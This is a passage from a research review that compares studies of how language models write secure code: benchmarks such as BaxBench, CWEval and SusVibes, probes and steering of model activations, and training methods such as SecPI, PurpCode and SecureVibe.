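The share of working servers that were secure matched the share with the oracle hint, which is impressive for a method without access to the tests. But the requirements produced only one more working, secure server than the plain prompt did. The secure share rose mostly because fewer servers worked. Every security test finished under both conditions in 17 scenarios. In four of these, the server was insecure only with the plain prompt, and no server was insecure only with the requirements. This is encouraging, but four cases are too few to rule out chance. When Claude Code wrote the servers with a newer model, the number that were both working and secure fell slightly, from 16 to 15 in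 one web framework and from 18 to 16 in another.

Six servers failed functional tests that the plain-prompt versions had passed. Two had ordinary bugs, and the other four were stricter than the tests allowed. One required passwords of at least eight characters, but the test registers a user with the password "pass1". Another would not start because the benchmark's secret key was too short.

A security team might want these refusals, while a developer whose existing customers can no longer log in would call them a fault. After obtaining the main results, the study's author replaced such test values with ones that meet published standards and retested the Claude Code servers. The version with delivered requirements then led by 20 to 17 in one framework and tied at 19 in the other. An outside group should repeat this test with values chosen in advance.

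The same study reports a clearer security gain on 59 short Python tasks from another suite, DualGauge. The share of programs that passed every security test rose from 44.1% to 78.0%, while the share that passed every functional test fell from 42.4% to 33.9%. Eighteen programs passed both sets of tests, up from 12, a difference that could be due to chance.

A language model judged these results, sometimes poorly. In two tasks, it marked every security test as passed, though the code had not run. Another task's function computes Fibonacci numbers, and an attacker could tie up the machine by asking for an enormous one. The model passed both the version written with requirements, which rejected the test's huge number at once, and the plain version, which ran until the test system stopped it after a minute.

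The tests also give no credit for defences they do not check for. Of the 28 BaxBench servers written with the requirements, 16 contained limits on how often or how heavily someone could use them. None of the servers written without the requirements did. A text search found these limits, so they may not all work, but an operator would probably want them. The same person wrote the study and designed the manual and the server, and security experts have not yet reviewed the manual.

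### Who finds the threat

The usual objection to this view is that people who ask for code do not know the threats. The automatic systems answer this only in part, because they shift the task of guessing the threat from the coding model to another model or a search tool. On CWEval, BRACE's analyst included the exact weakness among its first three suggestions for 58% of tasks, or 69% counting closely related entries. Gemma 3 4B, a small model, reached only 9% in the same role.

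The wording of the search matters too. Al Mamun and Uddin found the right CWE among the top five results for 89.1% of the same tasks when a model first described an insecure solution, compared with 47.1% when they searched with the task's own wording. A description of a bad way to write a log entry will probably mention line breaks, which are missing from a request for the entry.

These successes concern short functions whose requests often reveal where an attacker could get in. BRACE's analyst reads only the task, and Xu and colleagues acknowledge that it may miss weaknesses that come from how the coding model writes the program. In large projects, the threat may also depend on code elsewhere. Fable 5.1 protected Home Assistant's error log only after reading other parts of the program, and an analyst that had seen only the request would have had little chance of warning it.

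A supplied list can also omit a known kind of attack. In one BaxBench scenario, the manual's server returned 41 requirements, none of which dealt with text patterns that take a very long time to check. The resulting program failed the test for that attack, as did the plain-prompt version. The program written with the oracle hint, which named the weakness, passed. Once a security team knows about the gap, it can add the missing requirement, and every later request will benefit without retraining. Until then, the coding model has to notice the threat itself, and a long list of other requirements may distract it.

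## Whether models recognise risks they do not guard against

The arguments for training models and for supplying them with threats both depend heavily on models already knowing about attacks but not using that knowledge when they write code. A model without that knowledge would gain little from being given the name of a weakness, and a thousand training examples would be unlikely to teach it to understand attackers. Researchers have looked for unused knowledge by asking models to review insecure code and by examining their internal calculations.

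### Models that review their own code

Blain and Noiseux (2026), in *Broken by Default*, gave five models 50 programming tasks each, such as writing a C function that reads a given number of integers into memory. Their company's analyser, COBALT, looked for suspicious code and passed it to Z3, a program that searches for an input that would trigger the flaw. The C function fails when asked to read 2^30 + 1 integers, or about a billion. Each integer takes four bytes, so they need just over four billion bytes, but in 32-bit arithmetic that total wraps around to 4. The function then reserves four bytes and tries to write about a billion integers into them.

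Z3 found a triggering input for 90 of the 250 programs. Blain and Noiseux sent these back to the models that had written them and asked for a security review. One request timed out, and the models identified 70 of the remaining 89 programs as vulnerable (78.7%). Mistral Large caught all 17 of its own vulnerable programs, while GPT-4o caught 12 of its 18.

The researchers also repeated the 50 tasks with an instruction to follow security best practices and guard against integer overflow. The number of programs that COBALT flagged fell only from 162 to 152, or from 64.8% to 60.8%. The rate for memory allocation hardly changed, even though the instruction named the flaw involved. Blain and Noiseux conclude that models have the knowledge but fail to apply it. The small drop suggests that a reminder does little to make them apply it.

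The analyser may have been too strict. Six of seven selected findings produced real faults in test runs, but the overflow calculation assumes 32-bit arithmetic. On the 64-bit machines that most servers use, the multiplication in the C function would not normally wrap around, so a model that leaves out the check is not always making a dangerous mistake. The models are also old. The other three were Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Llama 3.3 70B and Gemini 2.5 Flash, and at least three of the five date from 2024. (Blain and Noiseux contrast the 78.7% with a vulnerability rate of 55.8%, but that figure comes from a later test with 500 tasks and seven models.)

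A more serious problem is that the models reviewed only code with a proven flaw. A model that called every program vulnerable would have scored 100%, so Mistral Large's perfect score could reflect either an ability to recognise flaws or a tendency to call any code vulnerable.

*REVA* (Lbath and Amini, 2026) shows how much this can matter. It tested VulTriage and VulAgent, two systems in which a language model gathers evidence over several steps before giving a verdict. The test used 435 pairs of C and C++ functions from PrimeVul, a collection that pairs each vulnerable function from a real project with a harmless version. The shares of vulnerable functions in the table follow from the published accuracy and false-alarm rates.

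| System and model | Vulnerable functions flagged | Harmless functions flagged |
|---|---|---|
| VulTriage, Muse-Glimmer 30B | 83% | 76% |
| VulTriage, GLM-5.3-Flash | 64% | 46% |
| VulAgent, GLM-5.3-Flash | 25% | 20% |

With Muse-Glimmer, VulTriage caught a larger share of vulnerable functions than Blain and Noiseux's models did in their study, but it also flagged nearly as many harmless ones. Blain and Noiseux's 78.7% detection rate could therefore come from models that can barely tell safe code from unsafe code.

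It probably doesn't, at least not to that extent. The two versions of a PrimeVul function can be very similar, and the danger may depend on code elsewhere in the project, whereas a missing overflow check is a textbook mistake. Stronger systems also find much harder flaws. *LLMs + Security = Trouble* (2026) notes that language-model tools increasingly find unknown vulnerabilities in software that experts had already tested heavily. Still, without safe programs for comparison, it is unclear how much of the 78.7% is recognition.

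### Warnings that nobody asked for

A model asked for a security review can infer that there may be something to find. In *Do LLMs Consider Security?*, Sajadi, Le and colleagues (2025) tested models without that cue. They gave 300 programming questions from Stack Overflow, all containing vulnerable code, to GPT-4, Claude 3 and Llama 3, and checked whether the answers mentioned the vulnerability.

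In one question, a developer asks why web addresses written to a file end in stray characters. The developer's code also turns off the check that a website is genuine, which would let an attacker intercept or alter the traffic. All three models explained the stray characters, but none mentioned the disabled check. Across the models and the two halves of the question set, warning rates ranged from 12.6% to 40%. These models are even older than most of Blain and Noiseux's, but the result suggests that seeing flawed code is often not enough to make a model warn about it, and that the model may also need a reason to look for flaws.

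Sometimes a model comments on a flaw in its code unasked but leaves it in place. Morkonda, Selim and Assal (2026), in *Security of LLM-generated Code*, gave seven tools, including GPT-4o, Claude 3 and Amazon CodeWhisperer, 81 Python tasks each. Depending on the tool, they found at least one vulnerability in 73% to 90% of the programs. In some cases the tool had added a warning to its own code, such as "This is HIGHLY insecure in a real application!" Morkonda and colleagues take this as a sign that the model was "aware" of the problem and put functionality first.

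They don't report which tool wrote that comment or how often such comments appeared, so it is an anecdote. It may not even show recognition in a strong sense. In another case, a tool turned on a web server's debug mode and added a comment that developers should turn it off before production. Programming tutorials often pair the same code and warning, and a model could reproduce both without weighing the risk. The tasks also didn't describe the wider application, so a model could reasonably have treated them as demonstrations. Even so, the information needed for a safer default was evidently available, since the warning described the change.

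In a less conspicuous example from the same study, the researchers used GPT-4o to look for six kinds of weakness (CWEs) that their static analyser missed or handled badly, and it reported 60 instances in code it had written itself. However, the checking prompt listed the six CWEs, and the researchers did not measure false alarms. *Security Vulnerability Patterns in AI-Generated Code* (2026) similarly reports that all the automation scripts three AI platforms wrote had vulnerabilities, but that a review with Claude Code consistently identified the common ones.

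### What a probe can read

A model may also hold information that does not appear in its output. As it processes text, each layer represents every token as a long list of numbers, called activations. Researchers can look for information in these activations with a probe, a small classifier. They record the activations for many examples whose answers they know, then train the probe to predict the answer from the activations. If the probe also works on new examples, the activations contain information about the answer.

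Sternfeld and colleagues trained probes to predict whether the code a model wrote would be both working and secure. The probes used the model's activations at the last token of the request, before it had written any code. The requests were the slightly altered ones from the team's mutation experiments. Each probe covered one model, one programming language and one kind of weakness. The researchers trained it on 80% of the altered requests and tested it on the rest.

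They scored the probes by AUC (area under the curve). This is the probability that a probe gives a higher score to a randomly chosen request that led to secure, working code than to a randomly chosen request that did not. Guessing gives 0.5, and a perfect probe gives 1.

The average was 0.753 for nine input-handling flaws, in which a program passes on an outsider's data without checking it, and 0.674 for nine insecure defaults, such as a weak encryption key. The figure was 0.830 for command injection and 0.584 for weak keys in DSA, a method of signing data.

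Sternfeld and colleagues suggest that a model settles the shape of a function before it starts writing. An input check adds lines to the function, so the model has to plan for it, whereas a key length is one number that it can choose when it gets there. Two exceptions fit this explanation. Insecure use of AES encryption had the highest AUC among the insecure defaults (0.761), and the secure version requires several new lines. XPath injection, an attack on searches of structured documents, had the lowest AUC among the input-handling flaws, and defending against it changes only the search text and its inputs. But the researchers sorted the weaknesses into the two groups by hand, and they acknowledge that someone else should verify the pattern.

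These results show that the request partly determines the outcome before the model writes any code, but not that the model recognises a danger at that point. Each probe was trained on variants of a single task, so it only had to learn which alterations made that particular program fail. Code that simply didn't work also counted as a failure, and probes trained to predict only whether the code would work did about as well. Some of the signal may therefore reflect programming difficulty rather than anything about attackers.

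Probes applied to finished code come closer to testing recognition. In *A Mixture of Linear Corrections Generates Secure Code* (2025), a 14-billion-parameter coding model answered yes-or-no questions about vulnerabilities correctly 40% of the time, which is worse than chance. A probe on the same model's activations was correct 82% of the time. Lbath and Amini found a smaller gap on PrimeVul. Their probe on GLM-5.3-Flash reached 60.0%. Direct verdicts from the models they tested scored 7.4 to 8.7 points below the probes, barely better than guessing.

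Asking a model for a verdict can thus understate what its activations contain. But 60% is a poor result, and the GLM probe gave both versions of a function the same label in about three quarters of the pairs. The probe also learned from thousands of labelled pairs, so some of its skill may come from those labels rather than from what the model would recognise by itself. Lbath and Amini's prompt even included a threat model of the surrounding part of the program, which AI agents had prepared in advance. When the researchers kept only the function in the prompt, accuracy in a validation test fell by 1.9 points, too little to rule out chance. They expect such context to matter more for flaws that span several functions.

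### What happens when researchers change the signal

A probe shows that information is present in the model, but the model may not use it. To test whether it does, researchers have to change the internal signal and see whether the code changes.

Wendlinger, Kowatsch and colleagues (2026), in *Security-by-Design for LLM-Based Code Generation*, did this with a method they call SCS-Code:

1. They showed a model a secure and an insecure version of the same program, labelled A and B, and asked which it would choose.
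2. They recorded the activations in a middle layer once with the secure answer filled in and once with the insecure one. The average difference over 50 pairs gave them a "security direction".
3. While the model wrote new code, they added this direction to its activations at every token, which they call steering.

The steered activation is *a* + α*v*, where *a* is the original activation, *v* is the security direction and α sets the strength. The researchers use α = 1 to steer the model towards secure code and α = −1 to steer it towards insecure code. The table gives secure pass rates for four of the six models. CodeGuard+ uses static analysers to judge security, while CWEval runs the code.

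| Model | CodeGuard+, α = −1 | CodeGuard+, unsteered | CodeGuard+, α = 1 | CWEval, unsteered | CWEval, α = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Lite | 47.3% | 52.8% | 60.3% | 16.8% | 20.1% |
| CodeLlama 7B | 42.9% | 42.1% | 48.2% | 19.0% | 20.1% |
| Mistral 7B | 37.1% | 44.2% | 48.7% | 17.0% | 18.9% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 50.6% | 49.7% | 52.9% | 13.6% | 16.8% |

Steering towards security helped all six models on CodeGuard+, and steering away from it harmed four of them. The steering direction came from comparing finished programs, so a signal connected with recognising secure code can also have some influence on how models write it. But the gains on CWEval were only 1 to 3 points, and more than three quarters of the steered models' answers there were still insecure or broken.

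Wendlinger and colleagues go further and conclude that models are "often aware" of vulnerabilities as they write them. They illustrate this with two versions of a password function, one of which uses MD5, an outdated method of scrambling passwords. The activations aligned most with the security direction at tokens in the secure version and least at tokens in the MD5 version. This is a reaction to particular code, and it may arise only once the model is already writing the insecure call. It doesn't show that the model considered an attacker beforehand, and one example isn't enough to show that models are "often" aware of vulnerabilities.

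Thang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *GoodVibe*, changed the model permanently. They asked it to label programs as secure or insecure and measured how strongly each neuron (a single position in a layer's activations) affected the error in its answers. They then selected the 50 most influential neurons in each layer and fine-tuned only the parameters attached to them, using examples of secure code. Neurons that behaved alike shared an update, so training adjusted an average of 1.9 million values in models with billions of parameters.

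After researchers used training examples to adjust neurons that matter for judging code, the average share of programs judged safe across six models rose from 35.1% to 87.5% in C++ and from 59.3% to 76.0% in Java. If these neurons also matter for writing code, the two tasks may draw on shared knowledge. A control experiment gives this some support, since adjusting the same number of randomly chosen neurons gave results that were worse by 24.0% in C++ and 14.9% in Java. Most of the Java gain disappeared, but more than half of the C++ gain remained, so much of the improvement in C++ came from the training examples rather than the choice of neurons.

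The measurements are also weak. A language model judged the code, and Thang and colleagues did not test whether each program worked as the task required. When GPT-5.2 was the judge, the gains shrank to 29 points in C++ and 5 in Java. Training and test tasks both came from CyberNative, the dataset in which some requests ask for a dangerous function. One of the paper's examples asks for a string that "will cause a buffer overflow", so the prompt for that task does mention the threat.

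When they selected the neurons most active during the judging task, instead of the most influential ones, only 50.0% of the C++ programs were safe, worse than with random neurons. An internal signal that accompanies a security judgement may therefore have little to do with producing it.

### From recognising a flaw to foreseeing it

Most of this evidence concerns existing code, and finding a flaw in it is a different task from foreseeing one. A security reviewer of Django's `verify_password()` can see the line that returns early and ask what it reveals. The agent that wrote the function would have had to foresee both the early return and the attacker before that line existed. A model could do well at the review and still fail to foresee the flaw when writing the code.

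Foreseeing a weakness doesn't always prevent it either. In more than half of the working solutions on SusVibes that still contained the flaw, Claude 4 Sonnet had itself listed the correct CWE. Models also left out the overflow check when Blain and Noiseux's instruction named the danger, though they could usually point it out in review. In such cases, the models may fail to connect a general warning to a particular line of code, which would fit the finding in *SecureVibe* that more secure agents more often plan and test for hidden requirements.

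The steering experiments don't separate these steps, because Wendlinger and colleagues changed the activations from the first token of the request to the last token of the code. The change could have affected the plan for the function or only the choice between a safe and an unsafe call. To tell these apart, researchers could change the activations only before the first line of code in one experiment and, in another, only while the model writes the code. Sternfeld and colleagues propose a related test that compares a probe that reads the activations during writing with one that stops at the end of the request. If models leave choices such as key lengths until late, the first probe should predict those choices better.

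Models, then, probably know about common weaknesses in short programs in some form, which favours methods that get them to use that knowledge. SecPI's experiment in which QwQ 32B learned from its own reasoning also supports this, and it measured new code rather than reviews. The case is weaker for real projects. On PrimeVul, mid-sized open models from 2026 could hardly tell a vulnerable function from its harmless version, so a method that only makes such models use what they know would help little. Lbath and Amini did not test the strongest closed models, which may recognise far more of these flaws.

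## Whether training works better when the threat is named

Users rarely know which attack to mention, but the people who train a model often do, because they choose training tasks with particular weaknesses in mind. If models know about attacks but don't use that knowledge, naming the threat during training might be a quick way to teach them to use it, as long as they can later do so without the hint. Two studies from 2026 tried this and got results that seem to conflict. In *SecPI*, training on worked examples that started from a named weakness did much worse than training on examples in which the teacher had to find the weakness. In *SecureVibe*, from September, a teacher with detailed hints produced the highest secure pass rate on one of two benchmarks.

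### A strong prompt that made weak training data

SecPI trains a student model on a teacher's reasoning traces after deleting the instruction the teacher followed. Wang and colleagues compared three instructions: a generic reminder, their structured instruction and an oracle hint. Before any SecPI training, they tested each as a prompt for QwQ 32B on CWEval. They then trained the model on traces generated with each instruction.

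The oracle hint was the best prompt for the untrained model, and the structured instruction was second. But the model trained on the oracle hint's traces was much less secure than the one trained on the structured instruction's traces. It was also much less secure than the untrained model with the hint in its prompt. With the other two instructions, training on the traces worked better than prompting.

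One training problem is to write a Python function that updates an installed package if a newer version exists. The danger is command injection (CWE-78), in which an attacker hides a second command in the package name. Under the oracle hint, the model begins its trace by describing the task and then writes that "the requirement is to avoid OS Command Injection (CWE-78)". Under the structured instruction, the model first considers how the function will call the installer, then notes a "risk of code injection if the package name isn't sanitized", and only after that recalls the number CWE-78. It then considers other risks, such as failing to check the package server's certificate.

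Both traces end in code that blocks the attack, by restricting the characters in the package name and calling the installer without a command shell. What differs is the lesson for the student, whose prompt contains only the request for an updater. The oracle-hint trace refers to a requirement that the student cannot see, and nothing in the trace explains how anyone could have worked it out. Wang and colleagues conclude that the hint makes the teacher skip the analysis that the student is supposed to learn. (They call the other trace's observation "unprompted", which is a little generous, since the structured instruction had asked for possible CWEs.)

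The hint may also have narrowed the traces. About two thirds of the training problems carry a single CWE label, so a teacher that sticks to the label discusses only one weakness, while a teacher that makes its own list discusses several. The experiment can't separate this effect from that of the missing analysis, and it covers only one student model and one test suite.

### Explicit rules in PurpCode

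*PurpCode*, from 2025, also hides hints from the student, but it gives the teacher much more than a CWE number. Its first stage, rule learning, works as follows:

1. The model receives a coding request together with general safety rules and a description of the weaknesses that the request is likely to provoke, often with bad and good code side by side.
2. It writes eight answers, each with a safety analysis before the code. For a request to load a file in the YAML format, the analysis should cite improper input validation (CWE-20) and choose the safe loading function over the ordinary one.
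3. Automatic checks reject unsafe or incorrect answers, and the researchers keep one that passes, if there is one.
4. They fine-tune the model on the request and the answer, without the hints about specific weaknesses. A short message about safety in general stays in the prompt.

The second stage is reinforcement learning on a larger set of tasks, including about 78,000 code security prompts. Amazon's static analyser CodeGuru checks the code. Like SecCoderX's reward, this one had to discourage empty answers, so Liu and colleagues gave the full reward only for secure code. They gave 0.8 for a refusal because some of the prompts ask for something harmful.

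The table shows how a 14-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model scored after each stage.

| Test | How it is scored | Before training | After rule learning | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CyberSecEval | CodeGuru | 64.9% | 68.2% | 76.6% |
| CodeLMSec | CodeQL | 39.6% | 54.7% | 98.4% |
| CWEval, Python tasks | Functional and security tests | 48.0% | 52.0% | 52.0% |
| HumanEval+ | Functional tests | 79.9% | 81.1% | 82.4% |

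The large gains are on tests scored by static analysers, one of which also supplied the training reward. On CWEval, which also requires the code to work, the full training programme added 4 points. Every CWEval score that Liu and colleagues report for this model is a multiple of 4, which fits a test of 25 tasks with one answer each, so the gain is probably one more task passed. The prompts in these tests also included general safety instructions, so the results don't show how the model behaves without them.

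The SecPI-trained Qwen 32B-D had a secure pass rate of 54.1% on all of CWEval, compared with 30.9% for the 32-billion-parameter PurpCode model. Wang and colleagues present this as a win for SecPI, a simpler method that cost less than $100.

Much of the gap existed before either method was applied. PurpCode starts from a model that was not trained to reason before it answers, while Qwen 32B-D had already been trained on DeepSeek R1's output and reached 46.9% on CWEval without SecPI. The secure share is a fairer comparison, and SecPI's model still leads on it by 85.2% to 64.1%. PurpCode's secure share is almost the same as that of Qwen 32B-D without SecPI (63.4%), which suggests that PurpCode's rules did little for the security of working code in these tests. On BaxBench, however, PurpCode's secure pass rate was slightly higher than that of the SecPI-trained Qwen 32B-D (18.4% against 17.3%).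 Neither paper tests PurpCode's recipe without the hints, so PurpCode's results give little evidence about whether the hints helped.

### What secure agents do differently

SecPI and PurpCode train models that answer a request in one go. SecureVibe trains agents, which can read a project and test their own work, and its design comes from a comparison of secure and insecure runs. Wang and colleagues, a team from Carnegie Mellon University, Microsoft Research and two other universities, gave the SusVibes tasks to GPT-5.6 Sol and the much less secure Qwen 3.5 35B under the same agent framework. They then searched the logs of working solutions for three kinds of behaviour:

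- Security planning: the agent identifies a risk in this particular task and proposes a response.
- Security coding: it adds a protective measure to the program itself.
- Security testing: it writes or runs a check of a security property.

GPT-5.6 Sol did the labelling and had to quote evidence from the log for each label. In a separate pass, it compared each action with the official fix to determine whether the action addressed the flaw that the benchmark tests for. During this pass, it had no information about which model had produced the log or whether the solution had passed.

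For the tasks that both models solved, the researchers checked whether a larger difference in the models' behaviour went with a larger difference in security. They also compared GPT-5.6 Sol's secure solutions with its insecure ones. The table gives the correlations for actions that addressed the tested flaw, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relationship.

| Behaviour | Between the two models, task by task | Among GPT-5.6 Sol's own solutions |
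|---|---|---|
| Planning | 0.497 | 0.285 |
| Coding | 0.652 | 0.469 |
| Testing | 0.186 | 0.199 |

The figure for coding is the highest but the least informative, because passing the security test mostly requires adding the right protection. The figure for planning is more interesting because the agent has to identify the threat before it can act on it. Its correlation of 0.497 means that differences in planning account for about a quarter of the variation in the security gap. Testing accounts for less than 4%, so the data support the paper's emphasis on planning much better than its emphasis on testing.

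Security testing in general did not have the same association with success. When Wang and colleagues counted every security test the agent wrote, relevant or not, the correlation with passing was −0.194. They warn that this doesn't show irrelevant tests do harm, since the agent may write more tests when a task is difficult. But it does suggest that an agent gains little from general caution unless it also finds the relevant threat.

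### Four training tasks

SecureVibe begins with fine-tuning on examples from MiniMax M2.7, an open model with 230 billion parameters. The model made 20 attempts at each of 240 training tasks, and Wang and colleagues kept only attempts that passed the relevant checks. The 1,648 examples cover four kinds of task:

| Training task | What the agent is told | Which attempts they kept | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|
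| Functionality-focused coding | The feature request, with a generic reminder for the teacher | Working and secure code | 505 |
| Security-focused coding | The request and the CWE or CVE to guard against | Working and secure code | 938 |
| Security planning | The request and a list of possible CWEs | A correct choice of CWE | 95 |
| Security testing | The request and the correct CWE | A test that tells the secure version from the vulnerable one | 110 |

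More than half of these examples name the threat, but differently from SecPI's oracle-hint traces. In security-focused coding, the hint stays in the student's prompt, so a trace can coherently refer to it. The planning examples then give practice in identifying the threat, although choosing from a list is easier than starting with only a feature request.

### A score for the finished program

After fine-tuning, one version of SecureVibe goes through reinforcement learning with rewards based on test results:

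| Result of the attempt | Reward |
|---|---|
| No change to the project | −1 |
| A change that cannot be applied | −0.75 |
| Code that fails the functional tests | −0.5 |
| Working but insecure code | 0.5 |
| Working and secure code | 1 |

Code that is secure but doesn't work gets −0.5 like any other broken code, so the agent cannot gain by deleting the risky feature.

Suppose an agent writes Django's `verify_password()` eight times. Two attempts fail the functional tests, five work but leak usernames, and one works and is safe. On SecureVibe's scale, the mean reward is about 0.31 and the standard deviation about 0.50, so each leaky attempt has an advantage of +0.38 and the safe one has +1.39. Training therefore encourages the safe attempt more than three times as strongly as each leaky one, whereas a reward based only on functional tests would encourage them equally.

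If none of the eight attempts is safe, however, the six working ones all leak, and each has an advantage of +0.58. SecureVibe still uses the group for training, because the rewards differ and at least one is positive. Training then makes the leaky version more likely, because the group contains nothing better. This is an obstacle on hard tasks. About 30% of attempts on AutoBaxBench earned the full reward, but only 15% did on PatchEval-Gen, whose tasks come from real projects.

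### Corrections from a copy with hints

The second version of SecureVibe adds a source of guidance that works even when every attempt fails. In *One Symptom, Three Levers*, a review of such methods, Robert and Qader (2026) explain the general idea, called on-policy self-distillation. The student and the teacher are the same model, but the teacher has extra information. In SecureVibe, the training runs like this:

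1. The student receives the ordinary request and writes its own attempt, without hints.
2. The teacher receives the same request, plus security instructions and hints about this particular task. It writes nothing. It reads the student's attempt and, at every position, gives a probability for each possible next token.
3. Training moves the student's probabilities at that position towards the teacher's.

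The quantity that training reduces, the loss, is:

L = E [ Σₜ D( sg[π(· | x′, y₁…yₜ₋₁)] ‖ π(· | x, y₁…yₜ₋₁) ) ]

- *x* is the plain request, and *x′* is the request with the hints.
- *y* is the student's attempt, and *y₁…yₜ₋₁* is the part before position *t*.
- π gives the model's probabilities for the next token, based on everything to the right of the vertical bar.
- D measures how far apart two sets of probabilities are, and is 0 when they are the same.
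- sg ("stop gradient") holds the teacher's probabilities fixed, so that only the student moves.
- Σ adds up the differences over the whole attempt, and E averages the result over many attempts.

Suppose the student has just written the line in `verify_password()` that detects an account without a usable password. It gives a 90% probability to returning immediately, 5% to running the dummy check and 5% to anything else. The teacher, which is given the hint that both kinds of account must take equally long, gives 30%, 60% and 10%. A common choice for D is the forward KL divergence, the sum of *p* × ln(*p* ÷ *q*) over the options, where *p* is the teacher's probability and *q* the student's. Here D is 1.23. (SecureVibe uses a related measure, a form of Jensen–Shannon divergence.) Training makes the immediate return less likely and the dummy check more likely. At most other positions, such as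 a closing bracket, the hint makes little difference, so D is close to 0. The student thus learns where its attempt went wrong, whereas a reward gives it one number for the whole attempt.

GPT-5.6 Sol wrote the hints after reading each task's vulnerability records and security tests. Hints that gave only the CWE category hardly improved security, so Wang and colleagues trained with the most detailed of their four levels. They infer that models know the category but have difficulty "turning it into a concrete threat against the code being written". Patir and colleagues similarly found that models could often identify a secure coding rule but were less reliable at explaining why breaking it creates a vulnerability. A model that has learned only the rule "validate input", for example, may validate the wrong thing.

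The hint-guided version keeps the reward for test results, so its scores show the effect of adding hints to that reward, not of hints alone.

### Small gains on real projects

The table shows Qwen 3.5 35B's results, averaged over three runs, on the two benchmarks that also supplied the training tasks. "Simple mixture" means ordinary and security-focused coding examples without planning or testing. The secure shares are calculated from the pass rates.

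| Training | PatchEval-Gen, functional and secure | Secure share | AutoBaxBench, functional and secure | Secure share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 58.3%, 13.3% | 23% | 33.7%, 18.5% | 55% |
| Secure solutions only | 62.0%, 9.3% | 15% | 48.1%, 27.9% | 58% |
| Secure solutions, then rewards | 64.0%, 12.7% | 20% | 48.3%, 28.3% | 58% |
| Simple mixture | 54.7%, 10.0% | 18% | 43.4%, 24.1% | 55% |
| Four tasks | 62.0%, 12.7% | 20% | 47.7%, 32.2% | 68% |
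| Four tasks, then rewards | 60.7%, 14.0% | 23% | 51.0%, 33.9% | 67% |
| Four tasks, then rewards and hints | 60.0%, 15.3% | 26% | 46.8%, 32.9% | 70% |

Training on secure solutions alone lowered the secure pass rate on PatchEval-Gen from 13.3% to 9.3%, even though every training example passed the security tests. On AutoBaxBench, the same training raised the rate from 18.5% to 27.9%, but mostly because the agent wrote more working servers. The share of working servers that were secure rose by only 3 points. A finished solution may not show how its author knew to include a defence, and Wang and colleagues think the agent learned to imitate how these solutions implement features without learning to look for threats.

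The 205 planning and testing examples seem to have helped. Training on the four-task set gave scores 8 points higher on AutoBaxBench and almost 3 points higher on PatchEval-Gen than training on the simple mixture, even though the two sets are almost the same size and the four-task set has fewer coding examples. The agent has to identify the threat in the planning examples and is told the threat in the testing examples, but Wang and colleagues did not try the two types separately.

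The hints had their clearest effect on the secure share, which was highest with hints on both benchmarks. They also slightly lowered the functional pass rate, and the researchers suspect that the hints sometimes made the agent focus too much on security. As a result, the hint-guided version had the best secure pass rate only on PatchEval-Gen. Its lead there was small, at 1.3 points (about one task in 100) over rewards alone and two tasks over the untrained model.

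Even this difference may not measure performance on new tasks, because the agents in the final two rows appear to have been tested on tasks they had already practised. The paper's appendix assigns 100 of PatchEval-Gen's 200 tasks to fine-tuning and "the remaining 100" to the later training with rewards and hints. AutoBaxBench's 560 tasks divide the same way, into 140 and 420. Since this leaves no tasks unused, the validation set that the paper calls held-out appears to be held out only for the fine-tuned models.

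SusVibes and BaxBench are the better test because they supplied no training tasks. As before, hints did best on existing projects (SusVibes) and rewards alone did best on new servers (BaxBench), where the secure pass rate rose by 6.9 points. Averaged over the two suites, the hint-guided version gained 4.8 points, and its lead on SusVibes also held for kinds of weakness absent from the training data. The agent's score on SWE-bench Verified, which measures ordinary programming, rose from 60.9% to between 63.4% and 65.0%, with the highest score coming from the four tasks alone.

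Wang and colleagues attribute the split to how often the agent succeeds. Rewards work well when some attempts in a group are secure, as they often are on server tasks, and hints help more when almost none are. The quality of the hints may matter too. On BaxBench, the hint-guided version did better on unsafe file paths and file uploads. The hints about file paths were unusually explicit and listed tricks such as links and parent folders.

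### Copying an answer and correcting an attempt

The two results may be compatible because hints affect each kind of training differently. This is an interpretation, since nobody has tested the two methods side by side. SecPI's student copies a whole trace from its first sentence, so if the trace begins by naming the weakness, the student learns to produce the conclusion without the steps that lead to it. SecureVibe's student starts its own attempt from the plain request. The teacher's hints influence the corrections, but the attempt never opens with the answer, and many corrections concern choices in the code, such as whether to return immediately. The student has also practised planning by that stage.

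A result from research on mathematical reasoning makes part of this more precise. *Overcoming Scaling Limits in On-Policy Self-Distillation for LLM Reasoning*, a 2026 paper, shows that a student cannot in general match a teacher whose predictions depend on information the student lacks. With forward KL, the best it can do is to reproduce the teacher's average:

student(next token | *z*) = Σᵣ P(*r* | *z*) × teacher(next token | *z*, *r*)

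Here *z* is everything the student can see, *r* is a possible hint, and P(*r* | *z*) is the probability of that hint given *z*. If the request and the project's files make a threat fairly obvious, one hint has most of the weight in the average, and the student can learn the right defence. Otherwise, it learns a compromise between defences against several possible threats.

The same reasoning would explain why SecPI's structured instruction was easier to learn from than the oracle hint. The structured instruction is the same for every task, so the student loses nothing essential when it is removed from the prompt. The oracle hint changes with each task, so the student can only guess it. SecureVibe's hints also change, which may be one reason its gains on real projects were small. However, an agent that reads the project's files has more information than a model that sees only a short request.

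Other work on mathematics gives reasons to doubt that the hints produced the gains. In *Privileged Information Does Not Guarantee Privileged Guidance*, Qiu and Agarwal (2026) trained three sizes of Qwen3 with and without showing the teacher a worked solution. Teachers without the solution often did as well or better, and whether the teacher was in its reasoning mode mattered more than whether it saw the solution. In *DOPD* (2026), giving extra information to the teacher alone brought modest early gains, then a decline as training continued. *Diagnosing On-Policy Self-Distillation for Reasoning Language Models* (2026) likewise found that extra context can widen the gap between teacher and student without making the corrections more useful. SecureVibe's teacher also received general security instructions, and Wang and colleagues did not test a teacher that had those instructions but no hints.

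*Graph Is the Verifier* (2026) assumes that hints can also help with copied traces if the teacher keeps them out of its reasoning. It trains a model to find vulnerabilities in existing code by imitating Claude Opus 4.7. Without a hint, the teacher wasted most of its effort on failed investigations, so the researchers gave it the CWE number for each vulnerable function, but no description, location or evidence. The teacher had to investigate with the same tools as the student and was told not to mention the hint. The student then trained on prompts without the hint. In SecPI's oracle-hint traces, by contrast, the teacher could quote the hint as a requirement, so the harm may have come from the wording of the traces as much as from what the teacher knew.

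SecPI and SecureVibe differ in too many other ways to support a firm conclusion about whether naming the threat helps. SecPI used short Python problems, an older model and hints that gave only the CWE. SecureVibe used whole projects, detailed attack information and a reward for passing tests. Neither paper tested SecPI's structured instruction with a teacher that corrects the student's own attempts, or SecureVibe's detailed hints with a teacher whose traces the student copies.

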